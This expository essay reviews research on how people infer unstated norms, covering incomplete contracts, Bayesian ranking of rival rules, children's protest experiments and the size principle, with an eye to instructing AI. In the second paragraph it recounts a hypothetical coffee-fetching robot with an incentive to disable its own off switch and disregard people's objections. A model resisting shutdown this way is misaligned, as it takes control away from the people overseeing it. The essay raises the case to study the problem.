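# How humans learn and infer unstated norms, and what the evidence means for instructing AI

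## What an unstated norm is, and why examples alone never settle it

An unstated norm is a standard that people expect one another to follow although nobody has put it into words. Ordinary requests depend on such norms. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a coffee from the café downstairs expects the colleague to wait in the queue, pay for the coffee, leave alone the full cup on a stranger's table, and come back promptly. If the colleague takes a mug along, it should not be the one the accountant regards as hers. The request mentions none of this, and most people would find it odd, perhaps insulting, to hear it all spelled out.

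Writers have long used errands like this as test cases. In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, Eskridge (1995) revisits an example the jurist Francis Lieber used to explain how people interpret laws, in which a housekeeper tells a servant to fetch some soupmeat. Eskridge observes that the order seems plain because the two share assumptions and nothing happens on the errand to challenge those assumptions. Writing in Scientific American, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. It might know that people would object, but its directive gives it no reason to take their objections into account.

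### What counts as a norm

A norm is a group's shared standard for which acts are acceptable, and breaking it draws disapproval. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) range from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Wynn, Satija and colleagues argue in *Reading the Room* (2026) that groups class almost every act as acceptable or unacceptable, so the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. Many norms are also arbitrary. People may keenly enforce a dress code that does nothing for anyone's welfare, and an outsider could not work out such a code by thinking about welfare.

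A sanction is any response that marks an act as a breach, such as a frown, correction, gossip, violence or exclusion from the group. Sanctions often carry little information because, as Wynn and colleagues point out, people who disapprove tend to go quiet, keep away or withdraw their help without naming the rule.

Psychologists distinguish between what people do and what they approve of, which can differ. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. The study *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* relies on this distinction, and researchers usually measure the two with separate questions. For *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), researchers asked children whether many adults, or many kids, in their neighbourhood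 would recycle, on a five-point scale from "No One Would" to "Everyone Would". They then asked what the children themselves thought of recycling, from "Never OK" to "Always OK". They asked the same two questions about littering and about keeping a library book forever. The second question measures the child's own view, which is not quite the injunctive norm, since a child may dislike littering but believe that the neighbours don't mind it.

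Adults too are often mistaken about what others think. The same encyclopedia's entry *Social Norms* (2011) cites interviews in which every landlord was willing to let to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Counting what people do doesn't reveal the norm either. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. The opposite case, a norm that people rarely appear to follow, is harder for an observer to recognize. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Someone who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though they hunted alone because of that norm.

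### Moral, conventional and local limits

The coffee errand has different kinds of limits. The colleague may not hurt people in the queue, which is a moral limit, or jump the queue, which is a conventional one. Treating mugs as personal is a local limit, a convention in this office that the office next door might not share.

Children draw part of this distinction early. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, review interview studies in which children from age three or four rate moral breaches as more severe than conventional ones, more deserving of punishment, and less dependent on context or on what an authority permits. But the two kinds of breach can overlap. Someone who jumps a queue breaks a custom and also does a small harm by making the people behind wait a few minutes longer. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology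 of norms*, place harm, fairness, queues and the proper preparation of food under one psychology of norms, and say it would not be a problem if a distinctively moral kind turned out to be largely a product of Western history.

How someone can learn a limit depends on where the information about it lies. A visitor who knows that elbows hurt can work out the moral limit on elbowing people in a café she has never seen. She can also apply the queuing custom she learned in other shops in the same country, though it may be wrong abroad. But to find out whose blue mug is in the office kitchen, she has to watch, ask, or get it wrong and see what happens, because her experience of other offices won't help.

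### Why examples and rules run out

Watching how an office treats some acts does not, by itself, tell a newcomer how it treats others. Suppose she could list twenty kinds of act that might come up on a coffee errand. A system of norms, at its simplest, sorts each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to do that. If she learns with certainty how the office sorts ten of the acts, 1,024 possible sortings remain. The eleventh act is acceptable in 512 of these and unacceptable in the other 512, so she has learned nothing about it from the first ten. Even after learning nineteen, she still couldn't tell whether the twentieth was acceptable.

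Any finite set of examples fits many norms, and those norms differ on cases the learner has not met. This is the problem of underdetermination. People get past it because they favor some ways of sorting acts over others, based on expectations that don't come from the examples. For instance, they expect similar acts to be sorted the same way, and they have views about which similarities matter.

A learner who is told rules in words faces the same gap. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a parent who says "You can't play in the living room". The child can't infer from this whether playing in the kitchen is allowed, or anything about what they are obliged to do. Learners may fill the gap with a closure principle, a rule for cases that no stated rule covers, but that principle is another assumption.

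A speaker who states more rules will still leave some out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on decades of work by economists and legal scholars on why contracts are always incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, working out and drafting every term would cost more than it is worth, and some conditions cannot be described unambiguously. In the paper's example, a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. There is no vase in the room when she is hired, but one later stands in her path. She walks round it because she takes her contract to include an implied term about breakage. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or her good name, or feel ashamed.

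Adding "avoid vases" to the contract would not fix it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the case to show this. In one version, the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The right action changes with each version, and the worker is expected to notice.

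*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) sets out a more radical argument by the philosopher John Searle. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. There are indefinitely many such assumptions, and nobody can spell them out without relying on new ones, because a sentence that rules out concrete also needs interpreting. If Searle is right, nobody could make a complete request, even with unlimited time.

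### Ranking the norms that remain

A learner who cannot eliminate the rival norms can still rank them. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that relates what someone believed before a piece of evidence to what she should believe after it. For two rival norms A and B and some evidence D it reads:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(D | A) / P(D | B))

P(A | D) is the probability of A given the evidence D. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds are how much more probable A is than B after seeing the evidence, and the prior odds are the same comparison before seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if A were true than if B were.

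We can work through the mug example with invented numbers. Norm A is that each mug belongs to someone. Norm B is that the ten mugs are common property, and people pick one at random. The newcomer comes from offices where mugs were common property, so she starts with odds of 4 to 1 against A. Then she sees the same colleague drink from the same blue mug three mornings running. If mugs are personal, the colleague was certain to use the blue mug again on the second and third mornings. If people pick at random, the chance of each repeat was one in ten, and the chance of both was one in a hundred. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, and the odds become 25 to 1 in favour of A.

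A third hypothesis, C, is that the colleague simply likes the blue mug and doesn't mind who else uses it. C predicts the three mornings exactly as well as A does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it would still be 1 after thirty such mornings. She can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a norm explains the regularity.

A sanction might help the newcomer distinguish A, that mugs are personal, from C, that the colleague merely has a favourite. Suppose she borrows the blue mug and the colleague frowns. If borrowing it draws a frown half the time under A and one time in twenty under C, the frown raises the odds of A over C tenfold. But she may also have finished the milk that morning, in which case the frown could reflect a norm about milk. How much the frown should change her mind depends on what she already thinks people frown about. She can use Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs,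 but it doesn't supply the norms to compare or the odds to start from.

### General principles or a shared background

Researchers disagree about where the missing assumptions come from, and there are two broad answers. One is that people apply general principles of inference that any learner could have. They favour hypotheses that make the evidence probable, and they reason about how the evidence reached them. For example, Stegall and colleagues describe earlier work in which adults extended a few stated rules to a new case by assuming that the teacher knew all the rules and chose the most informative ones. That assumption is not specific to morality or to humans, so another kind of learner should be able to reach the same conclusions given enough evidence.

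The other answer is that these inferences work only because speaker and listener share a background of unstated capacities, knowledge and concerns. The waiter serves the steak correctly because he, like the customer, eats, sits at tables and has pockets. Searle's examples strongly suggest that understanding depends on such background assumptions. They do not show that only a human could have them, since a learner might pick up facts about steaks and pockets from evidence, as it does other facts.

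Some positions combine elements of both views. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's particular norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out whatever norms they encounter, which sounds like a general skill. But they also think people have a cognitive architecture that makes public criticism cause distress, shame and guilt, and they suggest that a machine would need some counterpart to it.

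"Background" is too broad a term to test. It covers at least three things that don't always occur together, and each affects a different step in the newcomer's reasoning.

One is the set of rules that a learner considers at all. A norm outside that set has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. People readily consider "leave other people's mugs alone" but not "use only mugs bought on a Tuesday", though three mornings with the blue mug may fit both. Wynn and colleagues make the related claim that AI agents need a structural prior, which is a built-in assumption about the form a norm can take. Arbitrary norms suit a test of this part because learners cannot infer them from what helps or harms people.

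Another part is what the learner already believes about people and things, such as that hot coffee scalds, that people own mugs and grow attached to them, and that a frown usually means disapproval. These beliefs set the prior odds and the likelihoods. They differ between societies and between offices, so an experimenter can vary them, or tell a learner the missing fact and see whether the learner then makes the right inference.

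The last part is what the learner cares about. Someone may know that a passer-by needs money and give nothing, as Jensen and colleagues remark, and a sadist understands very well what the victim feels. Acting on a need that one recognises also takes some concern for the other person, or at least for what others will think. Concern may also help with learning, if it directs attention to the person an act would hurt before anyone has complained. An experimenter can separate concern from belief by asking a learner what the limit is and then watching what the learner does when the limit gets in the way of the coffee.

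## How young children infer a rule from a single action

Three-year-olds who see one person do something once often have to work out whether the person is following a rule or just has a preference, and a fair number of them decide that there is a rule. Most of the evidence comes from a method that psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig developed in the 2000s. An adult does something with unfamiliar objects, a puppet then does it differently, and the researchers record whether the child objects.

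A child who copies an adult may only want to please her or avoid a scolding, so researchers look for whether the child objects to what a puppet does. If the child tells the puppet that it is doing something wrong, she seems to think the standard applies to others too.

### The protest method

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught simple games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. One game, "daxing", used a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end. An adult used a small wooden bat to push a block across the board into the gutter, and called this daxing. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated that as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet called Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. Max had already got some everyday tasks wrong in a warm-up, so the children knew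 that he made mistakes and that they could step in.

The researchers sorted objections by their wording. Normative protest uses the vocabulary of rules, as in "It does not go like this!" Imperative protest is an instruction, such as "Take the stick!", which might express only the child's own preference. To check for that, the researchers also ran a control condition in which the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good and Max said only that he would show the child something. A child who disliked tipping would have objected here too. Three-year-olds used normative protest more often when tipping was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers also counted imperative protest.

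In a further experiment, 24 three-year-olds all learned the same game, which involved putting blocks into holes in a wall. Max always built with the blocks instead, and only his announcement varied. The children objected much more often if he had said he would dax than if he had said he would rather build. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) used location to mark the context, so that an act was a mistake in one place and fine in another. Three-year-olds kept track of that as well.

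These children understood that a rule can apply to other people and can be limited to certain settings. But an adult had told them which way was right, so they had not inferred the rule.

### Removing the words

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed 64 three-year-olds similar actions without naming a game or mentioning a right way to do them. For half the children, the adult used the child's name and made eye contact. The other half saw a stranger do the same thing for himself at a separate table. The researchers also varied whether the adult seemed to recognise the objects and know what to do, or looked puzzled and seemed to make something up.

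Children protested on an average of 2.47 out of four trials when the adult seemed to know the objects, and on 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he addressed the child made no difference. That result counts against the claim that signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what follows as general knowledge. The claim is part of "natural pedagogy", a theory by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely.

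A child can reasonably take the adult's familiarity as a clue, because someone who knows at once what to do with a strange object has probably seen it before and may have learned its use from other people. It is harder to explain why children still objected in about a quarter of trials when the adult had plainly made the action up. Schmidt and his co-authors suggested that the warm-up might have put the children on the lookout for Max's mistakes, or that children might assume by default that what people do follows a norm.

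### An improvised action with junk

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, added a condition that helps separate these explanations. Their first experiment tested 48 three-year-olds in a German city, sixteen in each of three conditions. In every condition, a woman rummaged in her bag, laughed at what she found, and did something odd with it, such as pushing a coloured object along with a piece of wood. In the pedagogical condition, she looked at the child and said "Look!" before acting. In the intentional condition, a stranger at a nearby table did the same thing for herself during a break from her paperwork. In the accidental condition, the stranger moved the object in the same way without meaning to and said "Oops!"

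The child then had a turn with the objects. Max, who had been asleep, woke up and got much the same result by another method, such as laying the piece of wood on top of the object and pushing. Each child went through four such trials. The researchers counted a trial as protest if the child objected in normative or imperative words, showed Max the woman's way of doing it, or told on him to the adult in charge.

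The second experiment, with another 48 three-year-olds, made it even less likely that the action was an established practice. An adult found junk on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell, a piece of bark and some crumpled sandwich paper, and put it in a trash bag. Later the woman took pieces out of the bag and improvised with them. The table gives the mean number of trials, out of four, on which children protested.

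| What the child saw | Objects from the woman's own bag | Junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical: she shows the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Intentional: a stranger acts for herself | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental: a stranger does it by mistake | 0.38 | 0.19 |

All the children had been through the same warm-up, and the object moved in the same way in every condition, so a general readiness to correct Max would have produced as much protest after accidents as after deliberate acts. The children seem to have responded to someone acting on purpose. They did not need her to address them, appear to know what she was doing, or use objects made for a purpose.

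However, the claim that a deliberate act is enough, without any teaching, rests on a modest amount of data. In the intentional condition, a mean of 0.81 across sixteen children amounts to 13 protests in 64 trials, or about one trial in five, compared with three protests after accidents. The main significance test pooled the pedagogical and intentional conditions and compared them with the accidental one. In a rough t-test on the published means and standard deviations, the difference between the intentional and accidental conditions falls just short of the usual significance threshold in each experiment, though the two results combined would pass it.

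Some children may have noticed the difference and been too shy to speak. In the 2008 study, children who corrected Max more in the warm-up also protested more in the games. Schmidt and colleagues left out the few children who had never helped or corrected him in the warm-up, but others may still have been reluctant to speak up.

The actions were also unusual. Pushing a snail shell around with a stick has no visible purpose, so a child looking for a reason might well conclude that this is how people do it. Schmidt and colleagues accept that children cannot be reading norms into every intentional act they see. For example, a child who sees her father reach for the salt with his left hand presumably doesn't conclude that everyone must use their left hand.

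### What teaching adds

Even if children infer a norm without being taught, teaching might make them hold on to it for longer. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, tested this with 48 German three-year-olds. An adult did something with new objects while announcing, for example, "Now I'm daxing", either to the child or alone at another table. Then five puppets came in one after another, and all of them did it in the same way, which was different from the adult's. Each puppet gave the child more reason to doubt that the adult's way was the rule.

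Children objected to the first puppet about equally often in both conditions. With the second puppet, those who had been shown the action directly used normative protest on an average of 0.42 of the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for those who had only looked on. The groups did not differ reliably for the remaining three puppets. Being taught seems to make a child need slightly more evidence before giving up the rule, but the effect appeared with only one of the five puppets.

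Butler and colleagues point out that inferring a norm too readily does a child little harm if she drops the inference when people behave otherwise. A child who kept insisting on the norm might annoy other children or be left out. By the second puppet, few children were still using normative words. They may partly have tired of correcting puppets, but that alone would not explain why the children who had been taught continued longer.

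### Other explanations for the protests

A child who says "That's wrong!" may not mean that anyone has broken a norm. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, suggest three other possible explanations for the protests in the daxing studies. The child may be siding with an adult whom Max has disobeyed. She may think Max can't manage the task and needs help. Or it may bother her that Max says he will dax and then does something else.

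They tested the last idea with a toy road and a traffic light. A father doll explained the rules of the light to two child dolls. In one scene, a doll announced that it would cross the road and crossed on red. In another, it made the same announcement but walked across the yard instead, which broke no traffic rule. Of 37 children aged three to five, only five said anything when the doll crossed on red. Fifteen spoke up when it walked across the yard, six of them in normative terms.

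Almost all of these children could state the traffic rule when asked, so most of them knew the norm but said nothing when a doll broke it. Protest rates may therefore understate how many children see a norm. They may also overstate it, since some children used words like "wrong" for a doll that had only failed to do what it said it would. Brandl and colleagues also acted out the original daxing game with miniature figures, and 15 of 32 children protested in normative terms, close to the rate in Leipzig. This supports the 2008 finding about taught games and suggests that the toy figures were not the reason children stayed silent at the red light.

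A mismatch between words and deeds cannot explain the trash-bag results, because in that experiment Max said only "Now I have that!" It is harder to rule out that the children were trying to help. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Turkish toddlers by Tuncgenc and co-workers, in which the puppet was either unwilling to do the action properly or unable to because its hands were tied. The toddlers offered more help when its hands were tied, but used normative protest no less. Either they missed the difference, or they used the language of rules in both cases.

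Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, offers an explanation in which the child has no concept of a norm. A child who has just seen an object move one way finds it unpleasant when it moves another way. She has also learned that "no", "stop" and "must" are "pushy words" that get other people to change what they are doing, so she uses them to bring back the familiar movement. Heyes doubts that these children are stating a rule, because seeing one person do something once gives them no evidence that the action is common or approved of.

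The simplest version of this explanation has trouble with the accidental condition, in which children rarely protested even though they had seen the object move in the same way just as recently. But Heyes also thinks adults reward children for copying confident, deliberate actions, so children come to expect something good from repeating those actions and dislike seeing them done differently. This version predicts less protest after an accident. Heyes proposes an experiment that could show whether protest depends on learned rewards or on grasping a norm. Researchers would reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then run the protest test. If protest depends on learned rewards, children should now object when the puppet copies the adult, whereas the rewards should make little difference if it depends on grasping a norm.

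Another objection is that the results may not apply outside the laboratory. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules of a game define the game and so are not social norms, which limits what studies of such games can show about how children learn norms. The trash-bag experiments avoid part of this objection because nobody mentioned a game, but little was at stake in them, and only Max risked being told off. Independent replication would help, because the studies closest to the trash-bag experiments come from overlapping teams working with German children.

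### Before children can protest

Infants' pupils widen when they are surprised, even before they know words like "should". Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, used this response to study 11-month-olds in Leipzig. The infants watched cartoons in which one character did something arbitrary, such as knocking two balls together, and a second character copied the action and joined the first. A third character then either copied them or did something different, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two either welcomed the newcomer with happy sounds or growled and turned away.

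The infants' pupils widened more when the group rejected a newcomer who had acted as the group did, or welcomed one who had acted differently. Neither growling alone nor a new action alone produced the effect. The infants seem to have expected the group to disapprove of a character who acted differently, which is close to expecting a sanction.

This evidence is tentative because only 29 infants gave usable pupil data, and looking time, the other planned measure, showed no such pattern. Köster and Hepach also measured normal pupil size over two seconds instead of the planned half second, because the shorter period left too few usable trials. They acknowledge that the infants may have been thinking about who likes whom. An infant could expect similar characters to get on without thinking that they must act alike. The infants had also seen two characters do the same thing, so the study does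 not show that they would infer anything from seeing only one.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps in a demonstration that do not help produce the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. In one task, an adult knocks on a jewel before putting it back, and the child may knock on it too. If children do this because they think the knock is part of how people do the task, then in over-imitation they are also inferring a norm from an action.

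Children who copy an adult's useless step may have misunderstood how the task works. As Butler and colleagues summarise it, Lyons, Young and Keil argued in 2007 that children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose as causally necessary, so they copy a useless step even though they can pick it out as useless when asked. Kenward and colleagues argued in 2011 that children are learning a norm. Other researchers think that children know the step is useless and copy it to be like the adult or to get on with her.

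The first two explanations predict different reactions to a puppet that skips the knock and still gets the jewel back in place. A child who thought the knock was necessary has now seen that it isn't and has no reason to object, but one who thought it was the proper way to do things still might. Kenward reported in 2012 that preschoolers who over-imitate enforce unnecessary steps on others, which favours the norm account. But according to Brandl and colleagues, the children in that study objected more when the puppet tried to polish jewels with a black marker than when it left out the knock. Children evidently also protest at actions that won't work, so an objection to a missing step is good evidence of a norm only if the child can see that the step made no difference.

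If over-imitation is about norms, children might copy more faithfully when an action looks like a custom than when it looks like a means to an end. *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* tested this by counting how many children repeated an action more than once, as the demonstrator had. Seventeen of 22 children did so in a normative setting and 20 of 22 in an instrumental one. Most children copied faithfully in both settings, which left little room for a difference to appear.

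However, Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that children copy useless steps less when doing so means giving something up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children think the steps are necessary, since a child who believed that would have to make the sacrifice or go without the result. A child who sees the step as a custom, or as a way of being friendly, can decide that it isn't worth the sacrifice.

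Children also depart from a demonstration that conflicts with a norm they already hold. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, Kenward and Östh (2012) had an adult act out a story in which one doll attacked another without provocation. In one version, a grown-up doll then punished the victim. When the 32 children helped retell the story, they tended to change it so that the attacker got in trouble instead.

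### What a child must already assume

A single action is weaker evidence of a rule than it seems. Suppose a child watches a woman move a snail shell with a stick. There are five equally easy ways to do it, and the child has no idea which is right, or whether any of them is. If there is a right way and the woman knows and uses it, the chance that the child sees any particular one of the five is one in five. If there is no right way and she picks at random, the chance is also one in five. The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing her choice does not make it any more probable that a right way exists. The child learns only which way is right if there is a right way.

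Seeing a second person act would help a child judge whether there is a right way to do something. If there is a right way and both people know it, the second is certain to do what the first did. If there is none, the chance of a match is one in five, so a match multiplies the odds that there is a right way by five. The children in the trash-bag experiments saw only one person. Her manner could also have been evidence, as it was in the 2011 study when the adult seemed to recognise the objects, but she laughed at the rubbish, which gives the impression that she was making up what she did. A child who still concluded that there was a right way must have largely expected one already.

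The child also needs to tell deliberate acts from accidents, assume that the right way for the woman is also the right way for Max, and decide which features of the action matter. The rule could have included the woman's laugh, the table she sat at or the hand she held the stick in. A child who tells Max "Push it with this one!" has treated the tool as part of the rule and ignored those other features.

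These children expected there to be a right way to do things. That expectation was mistaken with the junk, but it would serve them well with cutlery, greetings and queues, where there usually is a right way. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that it may come from an early motivation to identify with one's group. Heyes would trace the same behaviour to years of smiles and praise for copying adults. On either account, the children already had the expectation before the study began.

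## How people judge the scope of a rule from a few examples

Someone who has decided there is a rule still has to work out what it covers. Suppose everyone in an office of 40 people, ten of them interns, sometimes eats at their desk. In her first week, a newcomer hears a manager tell off three people for it, all interns, but nobody says whom the rule covers. Most people in her place would begin to suspect that it covers only interns, although a rule for the whole office fits what she heard just as well.

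### The size principle

Her suspicion has a simple mathematical basis. Assume that the people the manager tells off are a random draw from everyone the rule covers. If a rule covers K people, any particular one of them has a 1 in K chance of being the example. For several independent examples the chances multiply, so the likelihood of n examples under a rule r is:

P(examples | r) = (1 / size(r))ⁿ

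This holds as long as the rule covers all the examples. If even one falls outside it, the likelihood is zero.

Under the intern rule, the likelihood of the three cases is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000. Under the office-wide rule, it is (1/40)³, or 1 in 64,000. The evidence therefore favours the intern rule by 64 to 1, before the newcomer accounts for her prior beliefs. This is an example of the size principle. When several rules fit the examples, and the examples are drawn at random from the cases the rule covers, the narrowest rule gains the most support.

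Each further intern who is told off multiplies the odds in favour of the intern rule by four. Suppose the newcomer arrived thinking that office-wide rules were 20 times as common as rules for interns. After two tellings-off, the odds are 16 to 20, so she still leans towards the office-wide rule. The third makes them 64 to 20, or about 3 to 1 in favour of the intern rule. The office-wide rule became less likely, even though nothing she heard contradicted it, because three interns in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule applied to everyone. If the manager then told off the head of accounts, that would rule out the intern rule.

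The relevant size is the number of people who could have turned up as examples. If only interns ever ate at their desks, the manager could have caught only interns under either rule, so the three cases would be no evidence of the rule's scope.

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) used the same principle to explain how children learn what words refer to. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" might reasonably guess that the word means any dog. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, the word probably means only Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum argued partly against theories in which learners only cross out the meanings that the examples rule out. On those theories, the extra Dalmatians should make no difference, since they are dogs too.

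### Who chose the examples

The figure of 64 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption of a random draw. If the manager supervises only the interns and never sees anyone else eat, she would have told off the same three people under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the newcomer should keep her original odds.

Xu and Tenenbaum also tested whether people take into account how examples were chosen. Participants saw three objects that shared a made-up name and belonged to the same narrow category. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked one, and the learner then guessed two more and was told that both were right. The learner doesn't know how far the word extends when guessing, so the similarity of the guesses reveals little about its meaning. Both adults and children extended the word more narrowly when the teacher had picked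 all three examples.

Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment had only 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank repeated it five times, four times online and once in person. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant, including the largest, which had 347 participants after exclusions. Pooled with the original data, the results showed an effect about a third as large as Xu and Tenenbaum found in adults. People seem to take account of who chose the examples, but less than the first experiment suggested.

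The coincidence effect may be fragile. According to Lewis and Frank, Spencer, Perone and colleagues found in 2011 that it disappeared when learners saw the examples one after another instead of side by side, perhaps because they had more to remember. This is a concern for any account of norm learning, since people seldom see breaches of a norm side by side. The newcomer hears the three reprimands on different days, and by the third she may have forgotten who received the first.

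### Acts and outcomes

The scope of a rule also depends on whether it prohibits only causing an outcome or allowing it as well. Psychologists call the first kind of rule act-based and the second consequence-based. For example, an act-based rule in a park might forbid people to drop litter, while a consequence-based rule would also forbid them to walk past a wrapper and leave it there. People tend to assume that a new rule is act-based.

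Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that the size principle could explain why people read rules so narrowly. Everyone who breaks the act-based rule also breaks the consequence-based one, but not the reverse, so the act-based rule has fewer possible breaches. Suppose five people drop litter in a park, another 45 walk past it, and a warden scolds one of the five who dropped it. If the warden picks at random from those who broke the rule, the chance of picking that person is 1/5 under the act-based rule and 1/50 under the consequence-based one, so a single scolding favours the act-based rule by 10 to 1.

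In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants inferred that a rule was act-based after seeing a single violation, in which someone caused the outcome on purpose. But the size principle may not fully explain this result. A real warden would probably scold people who drop litter before people who walk past it, even if both were forbidden, so the scolding would be much weaker evidence than 10 to 1. Participants may also have expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

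Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, proposed that people learn to expect act-based rules, whereas some theorists think this expectation is innate. The learned expectation would be an overhypothesis, which is a belief about what rules in general are like, drawn from several rules and applied to the next one. Most of the rules people meet are act-based, so they come to expect that a new rule will be too.

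Ayars and Nichols tested whether people can form overhypotheses about rules, which are general expectations about what rules cover. They taught participants either three act-based rules, which prohibit only causing an outcome, or three consequence-based rules, which also prohibit allowing it, and then gave them a new rule to work out. Participants who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. In a third, participants read examples of laws that either punished only deliberate acts or also punished accidents. Those who had read about laws that punished accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

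It is surprising that three rules could make a difference. Someone who has learned 200 rules, all of them act-based, could estimate the chance that the next will be consequence-based with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the count. Her estimate would be 1 in 202. Three consequence-based rules would raise it to 4 in 205, or about 2%, a change too small to detect easily in an ordinary psychology experiment. Participants were therefore probably learning what rules were like in the experimenters' made-up setting, and their view of rules elsewhere changed little. A newcomer to an office also needs to learn what rules are like there. If the rules about the printer and the meeting rooms apply only to interns, she has some reason to expect that the rule about lunch does too.

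The studies show that evidence can change the original bias, so experience could have produced it. But an innate bias could also change with evidence, so the studies don't settle whether this one is innate.

### Whom a rule binds

Many rules bind some people and not others. For example, only cashiers may take money out of the till, and Turnbull reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists think that people acquire such rules through an automatic group bias. On this view, people assume from early on that whatever a group does is right for its members and applies only to them. Roberts and colleagues told children about two imaginary groups, the Hibbles, who eat red berries, and the Glerks, who eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry.

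Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people weigh the evidence instead. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, some Hibbles and some Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled each of four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other characters were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They also put the rule into their own words, then repeated the task with hats.

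The experiment varied the share of the island's population that belonged to the group in the video. When the share was 20%, seven of the 35 ribbon-wearers came from that group. Four violations in a row from those seven would be very unlikely under a rule for everyone, so the size principle favours the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. When the share was 80%, the same four violations favour the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1. The table shows how often people applied the rule to the other group, alongside the prediction for a Bayesian learner who initially considers both rules equally likely.

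| Share of the island in the group shown breaking the rule | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Adults extended the rule more readily as the group grew, which the size principle predicts. A bias triggered by group behaviour can't explain the change, because the same proportion of each group wore ribbons.

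The 120 children did the task over video calls, with groups of either 20% or 80%. Those aged seven and eight behaved much like the adults. They confined the rule to the group in the video on 17 of 51 usable trials when it was the minority, and on 8 of 45 when it was the majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so on 4 of 47 trials when it was the minority, and on 7 of 45 when it was the majority. On most trials they applied the rule to everyone, including the Zorg.

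The rules children stated in their own words varied more with the evidence. When the group was small, 45% of these rules applied to that group alone, compared with 31% when it was large. Partington and colleagues conclude that even the younger children noticed the statistics. That is possible, but these percentages cover all ages, and older children stated more of the restricted rules. The children's judgments were also quite noisy. On 22% of trials, they did not apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the group they had just seen breaking it, and the researchers excluded those trials from the trial-by-trial comparison.

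At every age, people applied the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased learner would. A learner needs some prior preference for broad rules to conclude from one group's violations that a rule binds everybody, because the size principle always favours the smallest rule that fits. Partington and colleagues suggest that this preference may itself be an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise.

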